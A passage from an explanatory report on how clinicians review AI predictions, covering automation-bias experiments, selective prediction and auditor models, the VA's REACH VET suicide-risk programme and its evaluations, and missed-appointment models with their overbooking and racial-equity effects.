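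When the study's dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 10% of cases (139 of 1,384), a measure called relative AI reliance. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer in 85.6% of cases (487 of 569), a measure called relative self-reliance. Perfect reviewers would score 100% on both.

Küper and colleagues report that the advice improved accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. The gain was small because the dermatologists rarely switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. The advice led them to correct 139 wrong answers and abandon 82 right ones, a net gain of 57, or about 1% of the 5,352 decisions they made if every dermatologist classified all 24 sets. Copying the AI every time would have corrected 1,384 wrong answers and lost 569 right ones, a net gain of 815, or about 15%.

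These dermatologists resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted nearly all advice. The experiment shows that a reviewer who rarely follows bad advice may still be using the system badly. Copying the AI every time would also be a poor policy in real practice, because one missed melanoma matters more than several unnecessary biopsies. Dermatologists with more experience relied on the AI less, and those who generally trusted technology relied on it more.

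### Nurses who accepted advice they trusted less

In a pilot experiment, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested whether people act on their doubts. They used an online survey company to recruit 59 people who said they were registered nurses and 9 who said they were physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, then accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated how much they trusted it. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost points accordingly.

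Clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. About two-thirds of their decisions were right. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Even if all 50 were for wrong recommendations, excluding them would raise the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations only to about 54%.

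Participants could see from the feedback that the system was wrong about half of the time, yet their trust fell only slightly over the session, and in one of the two sets of cases it didn't clearly fall. A hospital that surveyed its staff might find that they trusted bad predictions less and wrongly conclude that staff were rejecting those predictions.

The study is weak evidence about how nurses review predictions at work. Nobody checked the participants' credentials, and nurses don't usually make the final diagnosis in cases like these. There were also no cases without advice, so it is unclear whether nurses who accepted a wrong diagnosis were deferring to the AI or would have made the same mistake without it.

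### Why some clinicians follow and others refuse

| Participants and task | When the advice appeared | With wrong advice | With correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists rating mammograms | With the image | 20% to 46% of ratings correct | 80% to 82% of ratings correct |
| 44 physicians diagnosing written cases | When the physician chose to look | Average score 73.3%, with errors in half the cases | Average score 84.9% |
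| 223 dermatologists classifying skin images | After a first answer | Abandoned 14% of their correct first answers | Corrected 10% of their wrong first answers |
| 68 nurses and physicians judging written cases | With the case | Accepted 50% | Accepted 84% |

Some of the variation comes from what the researchers measured. A score for diagnostic reasoning can drop a little when a physician follows part of a wrong recommendation, while an accept-or-reject choice counts only complete agreement. The tasks also differed. A dermatologist choosing between benign and malignant probably has a firm opinion before any advice arrives, but a physician with a puzzling case and many possible diagnoses may not.

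Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking the advice matters most. In colonoscopy, software marks a spot on the video that might be a polyp, and the doctor can look at it. In one randomised trial with 685 real patients, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. But checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to verify. The idea fits most of these results, but none of the experiments here varied only the difficulty of checking.

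Expertise seems to protect clinicians against bad advice but also to make them less open to good advice. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors did, and the experienced dermatologists made less use of the AI. Relying less on the model is reasonable if the expert is usually better than it, but becomes a problem when the model is better, because experts may not notice.

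Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of accepting advice when unsure.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

If clinicians could see why a model made a prediction, they might notice when the reason was bad. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the model's output. In the 2023 Michigan trial, half of the clinicians saw heatmaps alongside the predictions. The biased models lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points and the other clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

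This was a favourable test for explanations, because the biased models relied on features that had little to do with the disease, and a heatmap highlighting the wrong part of the image should alert clinicians to the error. A heatmap would not reveal the error if a model relied on the right part of the lung but misclassified it, because heatmaps show which parts of an image influenced the prediction, not whether the model interpreted them correctly.

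In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 radiographers and radiography students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. After giving a first answer, participants saw the AI's heatmaps and later its diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students with examinations that contained an abnormality.

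Sánchez also objects that most explanation methods run after the model has made its prediction and only approximate how the model reached it. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction, and a small change to the input can change the explanation. A convincing explanation may therefore increase trust in a wrong prediction. The TREWS clinicians simply had too little time to study the starred measurements.

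These experiments give little reason to expect that showing clinicians which inputs influenced a model will, by itself, enable them to spot its errors. An explanation could still help if it pointed to something the clinician could check quickly, such as a mistyped blood pressure.

### Hiding unreliable predictions

Another remedy, called selective prediction, is to hide the predictions that are most likely to be wrong. The system shows a prediction only when it passes some test of reliability. Researchers who estimate the benefits usually assume that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide exactly as if the model did not exist.

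Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. For each of nine cases of acute respiratory failure, the clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting lung disease) had contributed, and chose treatments. They judged the first three cases without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either every prediction or a version that replaced unreliable ones with the message "the model defers to you".

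The predictions came from a real model that was right 75% of the time, so its mistakes were natural ones. The researchers chose by hand which predictions to hide. They picked 28 of the 135, on which the model was right only about 10% of the time. No hospital could choose so well, because it wouldn't know the correct answers in advance. The results for those 28 were:

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
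|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians diagnosed anyway | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions that clinicians missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the bad predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more conditions than they did without a model. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments, such as giving no antibiotics to a patient with pneumonia, rose by 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant.

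Clinicians who saw the bad predictions missed about as many conditions as those for whom the system hid them, and made twice as many false diagnoses, so a hospital that already shows every prediction would probably gain by hiding the worst ones. The additional missed diagnoses and treatments appear only when hiding predictions is compared with having no model. That comparison is weaker because the cases without a model always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

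Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the model's abstention to mean that the condition was absent, even though the researchers had made them confirm that they understood the message. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, and may have reasoned about them differently.

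On a ward, the misunderstanding could easily be worse. Many systems display only flags, so a nurse who sees no flag can't tell whether the patient's score was low or the system withheld an unreliable score. A hospital that withholds predictions would need to tell staff each time, and the experiment suggests that even an explicit message may not be enough.

Bad predictions hurt accuracy more among clinicians with less medical training. Accuracy fell by 21 points for nurse practitioners and physician assistants when they saw the bad predictions, and by 6 points for physicians. Hiding the predictions recovered 15 of those points for the first group and 4 for the physicians. The study was too small to test these differences reliably, but they fit the pattern among radiologists.

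### A second model to check the first

To hide bad predictions, a hospital must first identify them. One option is an auditor model, a second model that estimates when the first is likely to be wrong or uncertain. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested several auditors on emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and a Boston hospital.

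The researchers simulated the clinicians by taking the real decisions from the records and writing rules for how a clinician would have changed them after seeing a prediction. The simulated clinician always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took many drugs, had many chronic illnesses or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of warnings about other patients. It changed a decision only when the model predicted a worse outcome than the clinician had expected.

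Whether the auditor helped depended on which performed better, the clinicians or the model. In one task, predicting which patients would return to the emergency department within 30 days, the Vanderbilt clinicians' own decisions had an AUROC of 0.905 and the model's predictions 0.814. When the simulated clinicians saw every prediction, their AUROC fell to the model's level. With an auditor, it stayed between 0.905 and 0.914.

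The other task was to predict, on arrival, which patients would soon need intensive care or die. The model outperformed the clinicians, 0.868 to 0.772. The simulated clinicians scored 0.796 when shown every prediction, but only 0.773 to 0.784 with an auditor, because the auditors removed useful predictions along with bad ones. When the researchers substituted an artificial model that was right 95% of the time, auditing lowered the score much more, from 0.941 with every prediction shown to at most 0.842.

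A hospital would therefore need to know whether its model outperformed its clinicians on a given task before deciding whether to install an auditor. It can't fully determine this from old records, because if a nurse recognises that a patient is in danger and prompt treatment prevents the bad outcome, her judgement looks wrong in the records.

The simulation also assumes that clinicians go back to their original decision whenever the auditor hides a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption and found that real clinicians missed more treatments when a prediction was hidden. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how users would interpret a missing alert, and warn that users might come to trust any prediction the auditor doesn't hide.

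A second model can also advise the clinician without hiding anything. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

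This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies because it comes from a randomised comparison with real physicians. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the accuracy figure. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to catch, since there is no particular reason to expect other language models to make the same mistake that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's advice. But models trained on similar text may share natural mistakes, and the traffic light could then be green for a wrong recommendation.

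### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Clinicians who form an opinion first have something to compare the advice with. The dermatologists worked this way and kept most of their correct answers, but also most of their wrong ones. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that answering first did not make physicians stubborn. They showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, asked four questions, and let the physicians change each answer after consulting GPT-4.

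Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The physicians were willing to change their minds, perhaps because one question was so hard that only 12% had answered it correctly at first. But the study used a single case and planted no errors, so it can't show whether they would have rejected bad advice. When the researchers repeated the same prompts in 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended an answer that the study counted as wrong.

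*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before giving their own with physicians who gave their own first. The seventy US physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources averaged 75%. For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

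That advantage doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians did with its help, so anything that made them follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. If the AI's output had contained planted errors, following it closely might have lowered their scores. Even without them, in 8% of cases, physicians who went first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI than before.

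Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's analysis shifted towards the physician's. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had entered an opinion first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down an answer without showing it to the AI.

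Judging first also did not make wrong advice useful to the radiographers. The best argument for judging first may be that it creates a record. If a hospital stores the first answer, the advice and the final answer, it can later count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one, as Küper and colleagues did, whereas an override rate can't provide those counts.

### What simulated cases can't show about wards

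These experiments measure clinicians' answers to cases, not harm to patients. A written case usually contains all the information needed for a diagnosis. On a ward, some of it may be missing, but the clinician can examine the patient again, order a test, ask a colleague or wait an hour. This can make a wrong prediction easier to catch, though interruptions and heavy workloads make it harder. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, notes that most randomised studies of diagnosis with language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of an ongoing conversation.

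Doctors diagnosing patients on a screen also have nothing at stake, whereas in practice a misdiagnosis may lead to a death or a lawsuit. Jabbour and colleagues expect that this pressure could change how much clinicians rely on a model, but nobody knows in which direction. A doctor worried about a mistake might check more carefully, or might follow the model because ignoring it would be hard to defend afterwards.

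The mix of right and wrong advice in these experiments is also artificial. Sánchez objects that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a mammography system in clinical use would produce. Sepsis flags, however, can be wrong more often than that. In the four-system evaluation, at least 74% of flags from Epic's updated model were wrong when it was set to catch 60% of cases. Clinicians who see that many false alarms will probably become sceptical, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily they would follow a wrong sepsis flag. The experiments are more informative about systems that are usually right, and about patients who have no flag, because most of those patients don't have sepsis and staff have little reason to question the absence of a flag.

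An experiment that lasts an hour can't show what happens over months of use. The TREWS clinicians came to trust their system by watching it work on many patients. Sánchez describes a longer study at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software. Doctors there found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the software in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have become less watchful, but differences in patients or season could also explain the drop, since the study only compared two periods.

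The experiments with real clinicians all concerned either a condition the patient already had or the right care for that patient. The researchers knew the correct answer, and a clinician who doubted the prediction could look for that answer in the image or the notes. When a model predicts that a patient will attempt suicide or miss an appointment next month, the reviewer can check the facts behind the prediction but can't look up the outcome, because it hasn't happened yet.

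## Suicide-risk flags reviewed by a person

Suicide predictions are hard for a person to review because suicide is very rare and a clinician can't confirm the prediction even by examining the patient. The main example in this section is REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run throughout its health system since 2017. Every month a model ranks about six million patients by suicide risk, and staff review the care of those ranked highest.

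### From the monthly list to the phone call

VA researchers began with a model of 381 variables. According to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), the Harvard researcher Ronald Kessler helped them cut it to 61, including recent suicide attempts, emergency room visits, certain drugs, and diagnoses such as depression. The model estimates each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. It covers everyone who has used VA care in the past two years and flags the 0.1% with the highest estimated risk at each facility, more than 6,000 people a month in all.

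VA sets the threshold by rank, not by level of risk. A facility with 40,000 patients gets about 40 names each month whether its patients' overall risk is high or low, and a veteran who is on the list at one facility might not be on it at another where patients are at higher risk.

McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from VA's suicide prevention office, lists the steps that follow a flag. A coordinator at the facility opens a dashboard, finds the right mental health or primary care clinician, and gives them the veteran's name. The clinician re-evaluates the veteran's care, considers whether to add to it, contacts the veteran, and records these steps in the chart. VA allows two weeks for the review and the contact, and tells the clinician which facts in the record contributed to the score.

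Unlike a sepsis alert, the flag can't be dismissed with a click, but the clinician has wide discretion over how to respond. VA recommends measures such as more frequent contact, help with coping, and a safety plan (a written list of steps to take and people to turn to in a crisis), but requires none of them. If the model has flagged the same veteran before, the clinician decides whether further contact is worthwhile. The closest a clinician can come to overriding the flag is to review the case and conclude that the current care is adequate.

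In March 2017 clinicians completed care evaluations for 46% of flagged patients and tried to contact 43%. By September 2021 both figures were 99%, and 89% of the attempts at contact succeeded. VA had been sending monthly completion figures to regional leaders and helping the facilities that lagged. These percentages show that staff recorded the tasks as done, but not how carefully they reviewed each case. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to follow up with veterans who didn't respond.

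In October 2020, more than 90% of flagged veterans had major depression or a substance use disorder, and almost half had been homeless in the previous two years. Clinicians must already have known that many of these patients were unwell, so the flag is mostly a reason to reassess them.

### Why so few flags are followed by a suicide

In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) reconstructed the original model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of about 6.28 million patients died by suicide. The model flagged 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide within 30 days. Its positive predictive value was 0.054%, or about one correct flag in 1,850.

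The model has some value, since flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients. Their risk was still small, though, because suicide is rare. VA flags far more people than die by suicide in a month, so even if all 179 suicides had been among the 6,276 flagged patients, the positive predictive value would have been only about 2.9%.

Choosing a different threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model caught 90% of the suicides and wrongly flagged only 1% of other patients, far better than the invented sepsis model described earlier. Among VA's patients, it would correctly flag 161 people a month and wrongly flag about 63,000, so roughly one flag in 390 would be right.

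The figures are higher over a longer period or for a broader outcome. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, counted 84 suicides within six months among 30,288 flagged patients, or 0.28%. Any suicides the programme prevented can't explain much of this low figure, because it was 0.25% when the researchers applied the model to records from before the programme existed. For suicide attempts and deaths together, Harris and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 5.2% over 30 days.

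Asking a reviewer to agree or disagree with predictions like these makes little sense, because a clinician who always answered that the patient would not die by suicide in the next month would be right more than 99.9% of the time without helping anyone. Clinicians also could not learn much from their mistakes, as TREWS users might if hospitals told them what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed. VA has about 140 facilities, so an average one gets about 45 flags a month, but a flagged patient there dies by suicide within 30 days only about once every three and a half years.

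In REACH VET, clinicians consider a more useful question, whether this patient's care should change. The answer depends on both the risk and what the clinician might do. A phone call is a small burden and could help many people who would never have attempted suicide. It is therefore defensible to call 1,850 people when only one of them would die within the month, but not to admit them all to hospital against their will.

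The more serious problem may be the patients the model doesn't flag, who accounted for 98.1% of the suicides in 2018. Harris and colleagues call this group "lower risk" rather than "low risk" because some of its members are in considerable danger. A clinician who was reassured by the absence of a flag could easily make an omission error. Older methods also miss many people. McCarthy reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative for suicidal thoughts on a standard questionnaire.

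Kessler now thinks VA could choose its patients better. He told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would reach three times as many of those who die by suicide, for the same money and effort. This estimate comes from his own ongoing research, so it needs independent confirmation.

### Did the programme prevent suicides?

A simple before-and-after comparison of flagged patients would make almost any programme look successful, because of regression to the mean. People reach the top of the list when they are doing especially badly, often just after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve without the programme.

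McCarthy and colleagues dealt with this by making three comparisons, a design called triple differences. They measured how patients' outcomes changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after. They compared this with the change among patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme began. They also tracked patients just below the threshold in both periods, to allow for other changes in VA care. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt.

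| Period | Top 0.1% of risk | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |

Attempts fell by 10 points among flagged patients, but most of that fall would probably have happened without REACH VET. Based on the comparisons, the programme might explain 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised this estimate to 5 points. It is odd for such a simple adjustment to more than double an estimate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The groups' attempt rates were also following slightly different trends before the flags, which weakens the comparison. However, staff who watch patients more closely may record attempts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit.

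Other outcomes also improved a little. Flagged patients completed more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those with no recent safety plan, 16.8% got a new one within six months, compared with 12.8% before the programme. About five in six still had no new plan, even though a clinician was supposed to have reviewed their care.

The evaluation found no reduction in suicide deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, looked again with more patients and up to two years of follow-up. The hazard ratio for suicide, which compares how quickly deaths occur in two groups (1 means no difference), was 1.25 at one year (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at two years (0.68 to 1.24). Neither result clearly differs from 1, and deaths from all causes didn't change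 either.

These results can't rule out a modest benefit. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over a year, and they had fewer than 250,000. They also suggest that the programme may work less well for men and for people who use more lethal methods, who are more likely to die when they attempt suicide. Still, the evidence doesn't support David Shulkin's claim to Government Executive that later research had shown REACH VET to be saving lives. Shulkin led VA's health system when it began the programme. VA's own staff carried out both evaluations, and neither randomly assigned patients to the programme.

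### Women veterans and the 2025 revision

*Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) summarises what the Fuller Project, a news organisation that covers women's issues, found when it examined the model's variables in 2024. The model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no comparable group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, which are both linked to suicide among women veterans. One in three women veterans tell their VA clinician that they experienced military sexual trauma, compared with one in 50 men. The suicide rate among women veterans rose by 24% between 2020 and 2021, nearly four times the increase among men.

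The data used to build the 381-variable version included reports of military sexual trauma. VA probably dropped this variable when it shortened the list, because that process keeps the variables that most improve accuracy across all patients. Only about 7% of the flagged patients in the 2021 evaluation were women, and a variable that matters mainly for women can considerably improve predictions for them while adding little to overall accuracy.

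A missing variable doesn't by itself prove that the model worked less well for women, since other variables, such as psychiatric diagnoses, may carry some of the same information. Checking this would require separate figures for the share of suicides the model caught among women and among men, but VA relied on overall accuracy figures.

VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. It adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says that the developers used records of more than 7 million veterans and 650 predictors, and that the model finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. These are the developers' claims about prediction, and the published evaluations of patients' outcomes all concern the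 old model. The ceiling of about 2.8% also applies to the new model as long as VA flags the top 0.1% each month.

### What veterans hear and what patients fear

VA recommends that clinicians tell veterans about the model unless there is a clinical reason not to, but it gives them no script. Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, told Government Executive that a caller might begin, "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide at the present time", then offer help and ask what the veteran wants. This is frank about the reason for the call, but "elevated risk" could mean one chance in two or one in 1,850, and a frightened listener may well assume something closer to the first. The wording also doesn't explain that a computer raised the concern, rather than someone who knows the veteran.

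Researchers know little about how veterans experience these calls. Shulkin recalled clinicians' stories of veterans who were amazed that someone had called at the worst time of their lives, but these stories don't include anyone who found the call upsetting. Two British interview studies from 2026 examine patients' fears in more detail, but both concern hypothetical systems and neither covers suicide alerts.

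For *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, Eisner, Ball and colleagues (2026) interviewed 58 people about a phone system that would warn of a relapse. Some feared that an alert would lead clinicians to increase their medication or have them sectioned (compulsorily admitted to hospital). "I just don't want to be sectioned again," one said. Another had already had three people arrive ready to section her after her mother phoned the care team, with no algorithm involved.

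Others feared that overworked staff would ignore the alerts, and one participant thought that being flagged and then getting no extra support would feel like rejection. Both fears are about what happens after a patient is flagged, so a more accurate model would only partly address them.

Most participants wanted a person to check each alert, ideally by calling to ask how they were. Those who trusted their clinicians often saw false alarms as a minor problem that a conversation could clear up. Participants who had experienced forced treatment were less reassured, and one worried that alerts would give clinicians "ammunition". Such patients may fear human review more than any other part of the system. If a patient says an alert is wrong, the clinician might also take the denial as a symptom, and some participants accepted that they might not recognise their own relapse.

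Higson-Sweeney, Peycheva and Breedvelt (2026), in *‘It is just a prediction; it’s, like, not fact’*, interviewed 25 people aged 16 to 25 about tools that would predict depression or anxiety. Many found the idea of a risk score deterministic. One said that a 90% chance of developing depression would sound "pretty sure". Some worried that a high score would make people watch themselves for symptoms until they became ill. A low score could also do harm if someone who was struggling took it as a reason not to ask for help. Participants saw benefits too, such as being taken seriously and getting support sooner. They wanted a professional to confirm the score and explain it.

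The interviewers described the tools as producing a score or label, which may have encouraged participants to think in fixed categories. They also excluded anyone with current suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how a suicide flag would affect the people most likely to receive one. But the young people's concern about certainty matters even more for suicide, where a true statement such as "you are in the top 0.1%" can sound like a forecast of death.

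One participant in Eisner and colleagues' study would agree to monitoring only if false alarms did not stay on their record. REACH VET requires both the coordinator and the clinician to document each case in the veteran's chart, where later clinicians can read it. The two evaluations counted appointments, admissions, suicide attempts and deaths, but did not measure whether those notes changed how anyone treated the veteran afterwards.

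## Missed-appointment predictions used by scheduling staff

Missed appointments are far more common than suicides, and staff find out within days whether a prediction was right. Patients in England missed about 8 million of 124.5 million outpatient appointments in a single year, at a cost of around £1.2 billion, according to National Health Executive's *AI expansion launched to tackle missed appointments*. NHS North East London's *Reducing DNAs Toolkit for London* (2025) puts the rate at London's hospital trusts at 9.5%, or 106,356 appointments in one month. ("DNA" is the health service's abbreviation for "did not attend".)

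A no-show model estimates the probability that a patient will miss a particular appointment without cancelling in time. Hospitals define "in time" differently. The University Hospital of Zurich counts anyone who gives less than two days' notice as a no-show, because staff can rarely refill the slot after that.

### What the models know about a patient

*Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reviews fifteen years of models that predict missed appointments and finds that nearly all use the same predictors. Patients who have missed appointments before are more likely to miss the next one, and so are patients who booked a long time ahead. Distance from the clinic, age and type of insurance also appear often. Published accuracy ranges from 52% to 99.44%, but Flagel doesn't believe the highest figures because human behaviour is so unpredictable.

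The Zurich model had a more ordinary result, with an AUROC of 0.65 in development and 0.61 in live use. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, trained it on 38,141 MRI appointments. Two of the strongest predictors were the patient's past no-show rate and a missing reason for the scan in the record. The share of appointments with no reason recorded then fell from about 14% to 5% or 6%, which may be part of why the AUROC dropped.

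Most patients flagged by a no-show model do attend. In the Zurich trial described below, 22% of the flagged patients who got no reminder call missed their scan. The models also miss many no-shows. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, 2026) found that the highest-scoring fifth of visits at a US joint-replacement clinic included about 60% of the no-shows. The other 40% or so were among visits with lower risk scores.

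### The same flag can bring help or a longer wait

A scheduler or clerk usually acts on the missed-appointment score, and no clinician reviews the decision. California's exemption of scheduling tools, covered in a later section, also treats this as office work. Often nobody has decided what the score is for. Flagel describes a large US health system that scores every appointment at booking and again each night in the week before the visit, but lets each department decide how to respond.

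A scheduler can use the flag to help the patient, with a phone call, a lift to the clinic or a video appointment, or to protect the clinic, by booking a second patient into the same slot. Some tools do both. NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024) announced software for ten more hospital trusts. The software gives evening and weekend appointments to people who can't easily take time off work, and Digital Health reports that it also makes "back-up bookings".

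Suppose two patients share a slot, and each has a 50% chance of attending. If their attendance is independent, meaning that whether one comes tells you nothing about whether the other will, the possibilities are:

| Who comes | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% × 50% = 25% | One patient waits |
| Exactly one | 50% | Nobody waits |
| Neither | 50% × 50% = 25% | The doctor is idle |

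If each patient has a 50% chance of attending, booking one per slot would leave the doctor idle half the time. Double-booking halves that idle time, but it looks less attractive for the patients, because anyone who attends has a 50% chance of finding the other patient there too.

Attendance by two patients booked into the same slot isn't always independent, because a snowstorm can keep both at home. In the extreme case, the same events decide whether both come. If each patient has a 50% chance of attending, both would then come half the time, and neither would come the other half. The doctor would be idle as often as with a single booking, and double-booking would only add waiting.

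The arithmetic also depends heavily on the 50% figure. Patients in Zurich weren't double-booked, but if a clinic paired two patients like those flagged there, each with a 78% chance of attending, both would come about 61% of the time and one would have to wait.

### Overbooking and race

Suppose a clinic has four patients and three slots, so two patients must share a slot. Two of the patients have a 50% chance of attending and the other two have a 90% chance. The chance that both patients in the shared slot attend is 25% if they are the two unreliable patients, 45% if the pair is mixed, and 81% if they are the two reliable ones. A program that minimises waiting will therefore always give the shared slot, which is the worst one, to the unreliable patients, even though nobody designed it to treat them badly.

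Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments than its other patients. Standard scheduling methods minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. On the clinic's data, those methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than the others.

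The researchers then had the program minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. The program could no longer reduce its total by concentrating the waiting in one group. The racial gap disappeared, and the schedule cost was similar to that of the standard method. Some of the waiting presumably moved to other patients.

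The drawback is that the scheduling program has to use patients' race explicitly. Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that ignored race, but those failed to achieve both fairness and efficiency, probably because past absences and insurance carry much of the same information as race. A hospital unwilling to use race in booking could choose not to overbook based on predictions. Flagel cites a US academic health system that did this on equity grounds and used its model for outreach instead.

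Clinics can also overbook without imposing the wait on the patient with the high score. In *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues describe an endoscopy trial in which researchers offered the extra places to other patients as "fast track" appointments. Those who accepted got an appointment within two weeks instead of waiting more than 30 days, but had no fixed time and might have to wait for hours that day. African American patients were twice as likely as white patients to accept. I think the important difference is that these patients chose to risk a long wait in exchange for an earlier appointment.

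### The MetroHealth trial

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, Ohio, that treats many poor patients, used a model that predicts missed appointments to decide whom to phone. Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues tested the calls in a randomised trial between January and September 2022 (*Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders*, 2023). The trial covered adult internal medicine patients with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing their appointment. All of them got the usual automated reminders. Schedulers also phoned a randomly selected group and offered transport or a telehealth appointment to anyone who mentioned an obstacle.

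In Flagel, 33% of the 2,858 patients assigned to receive a call missed their appointment, compared with 36% of the 2,982 who weren't. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% with an assigned call and 42% without. The calls prevented about one missed appointment for every 33 patients assigned to receive one, and about one for every 17 Black patients assigned to receive one.

Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) reports a "36% reduction in no-show rates" among Black patients. This looks like a mistake, because the rate fell from 42% to 36% after the calls, a drop of six percentage points, or about 14% in relative terms. The smaller effect is still worthwhile, and it narrowed the racial gap. Tarabichi told the university that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone and, because they had less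 internet access, less likely to see electronic reminders.

The offer of telehealth may also have helped, though the trial can't separate its effect from that of the call. In *Closing the gap*, an observational study of US patients, the adjusted odds of missing a visit were 63% lower for telehealth than for in-person care. Black and Hispanic patients still missed telehealth visits more often than white patients.

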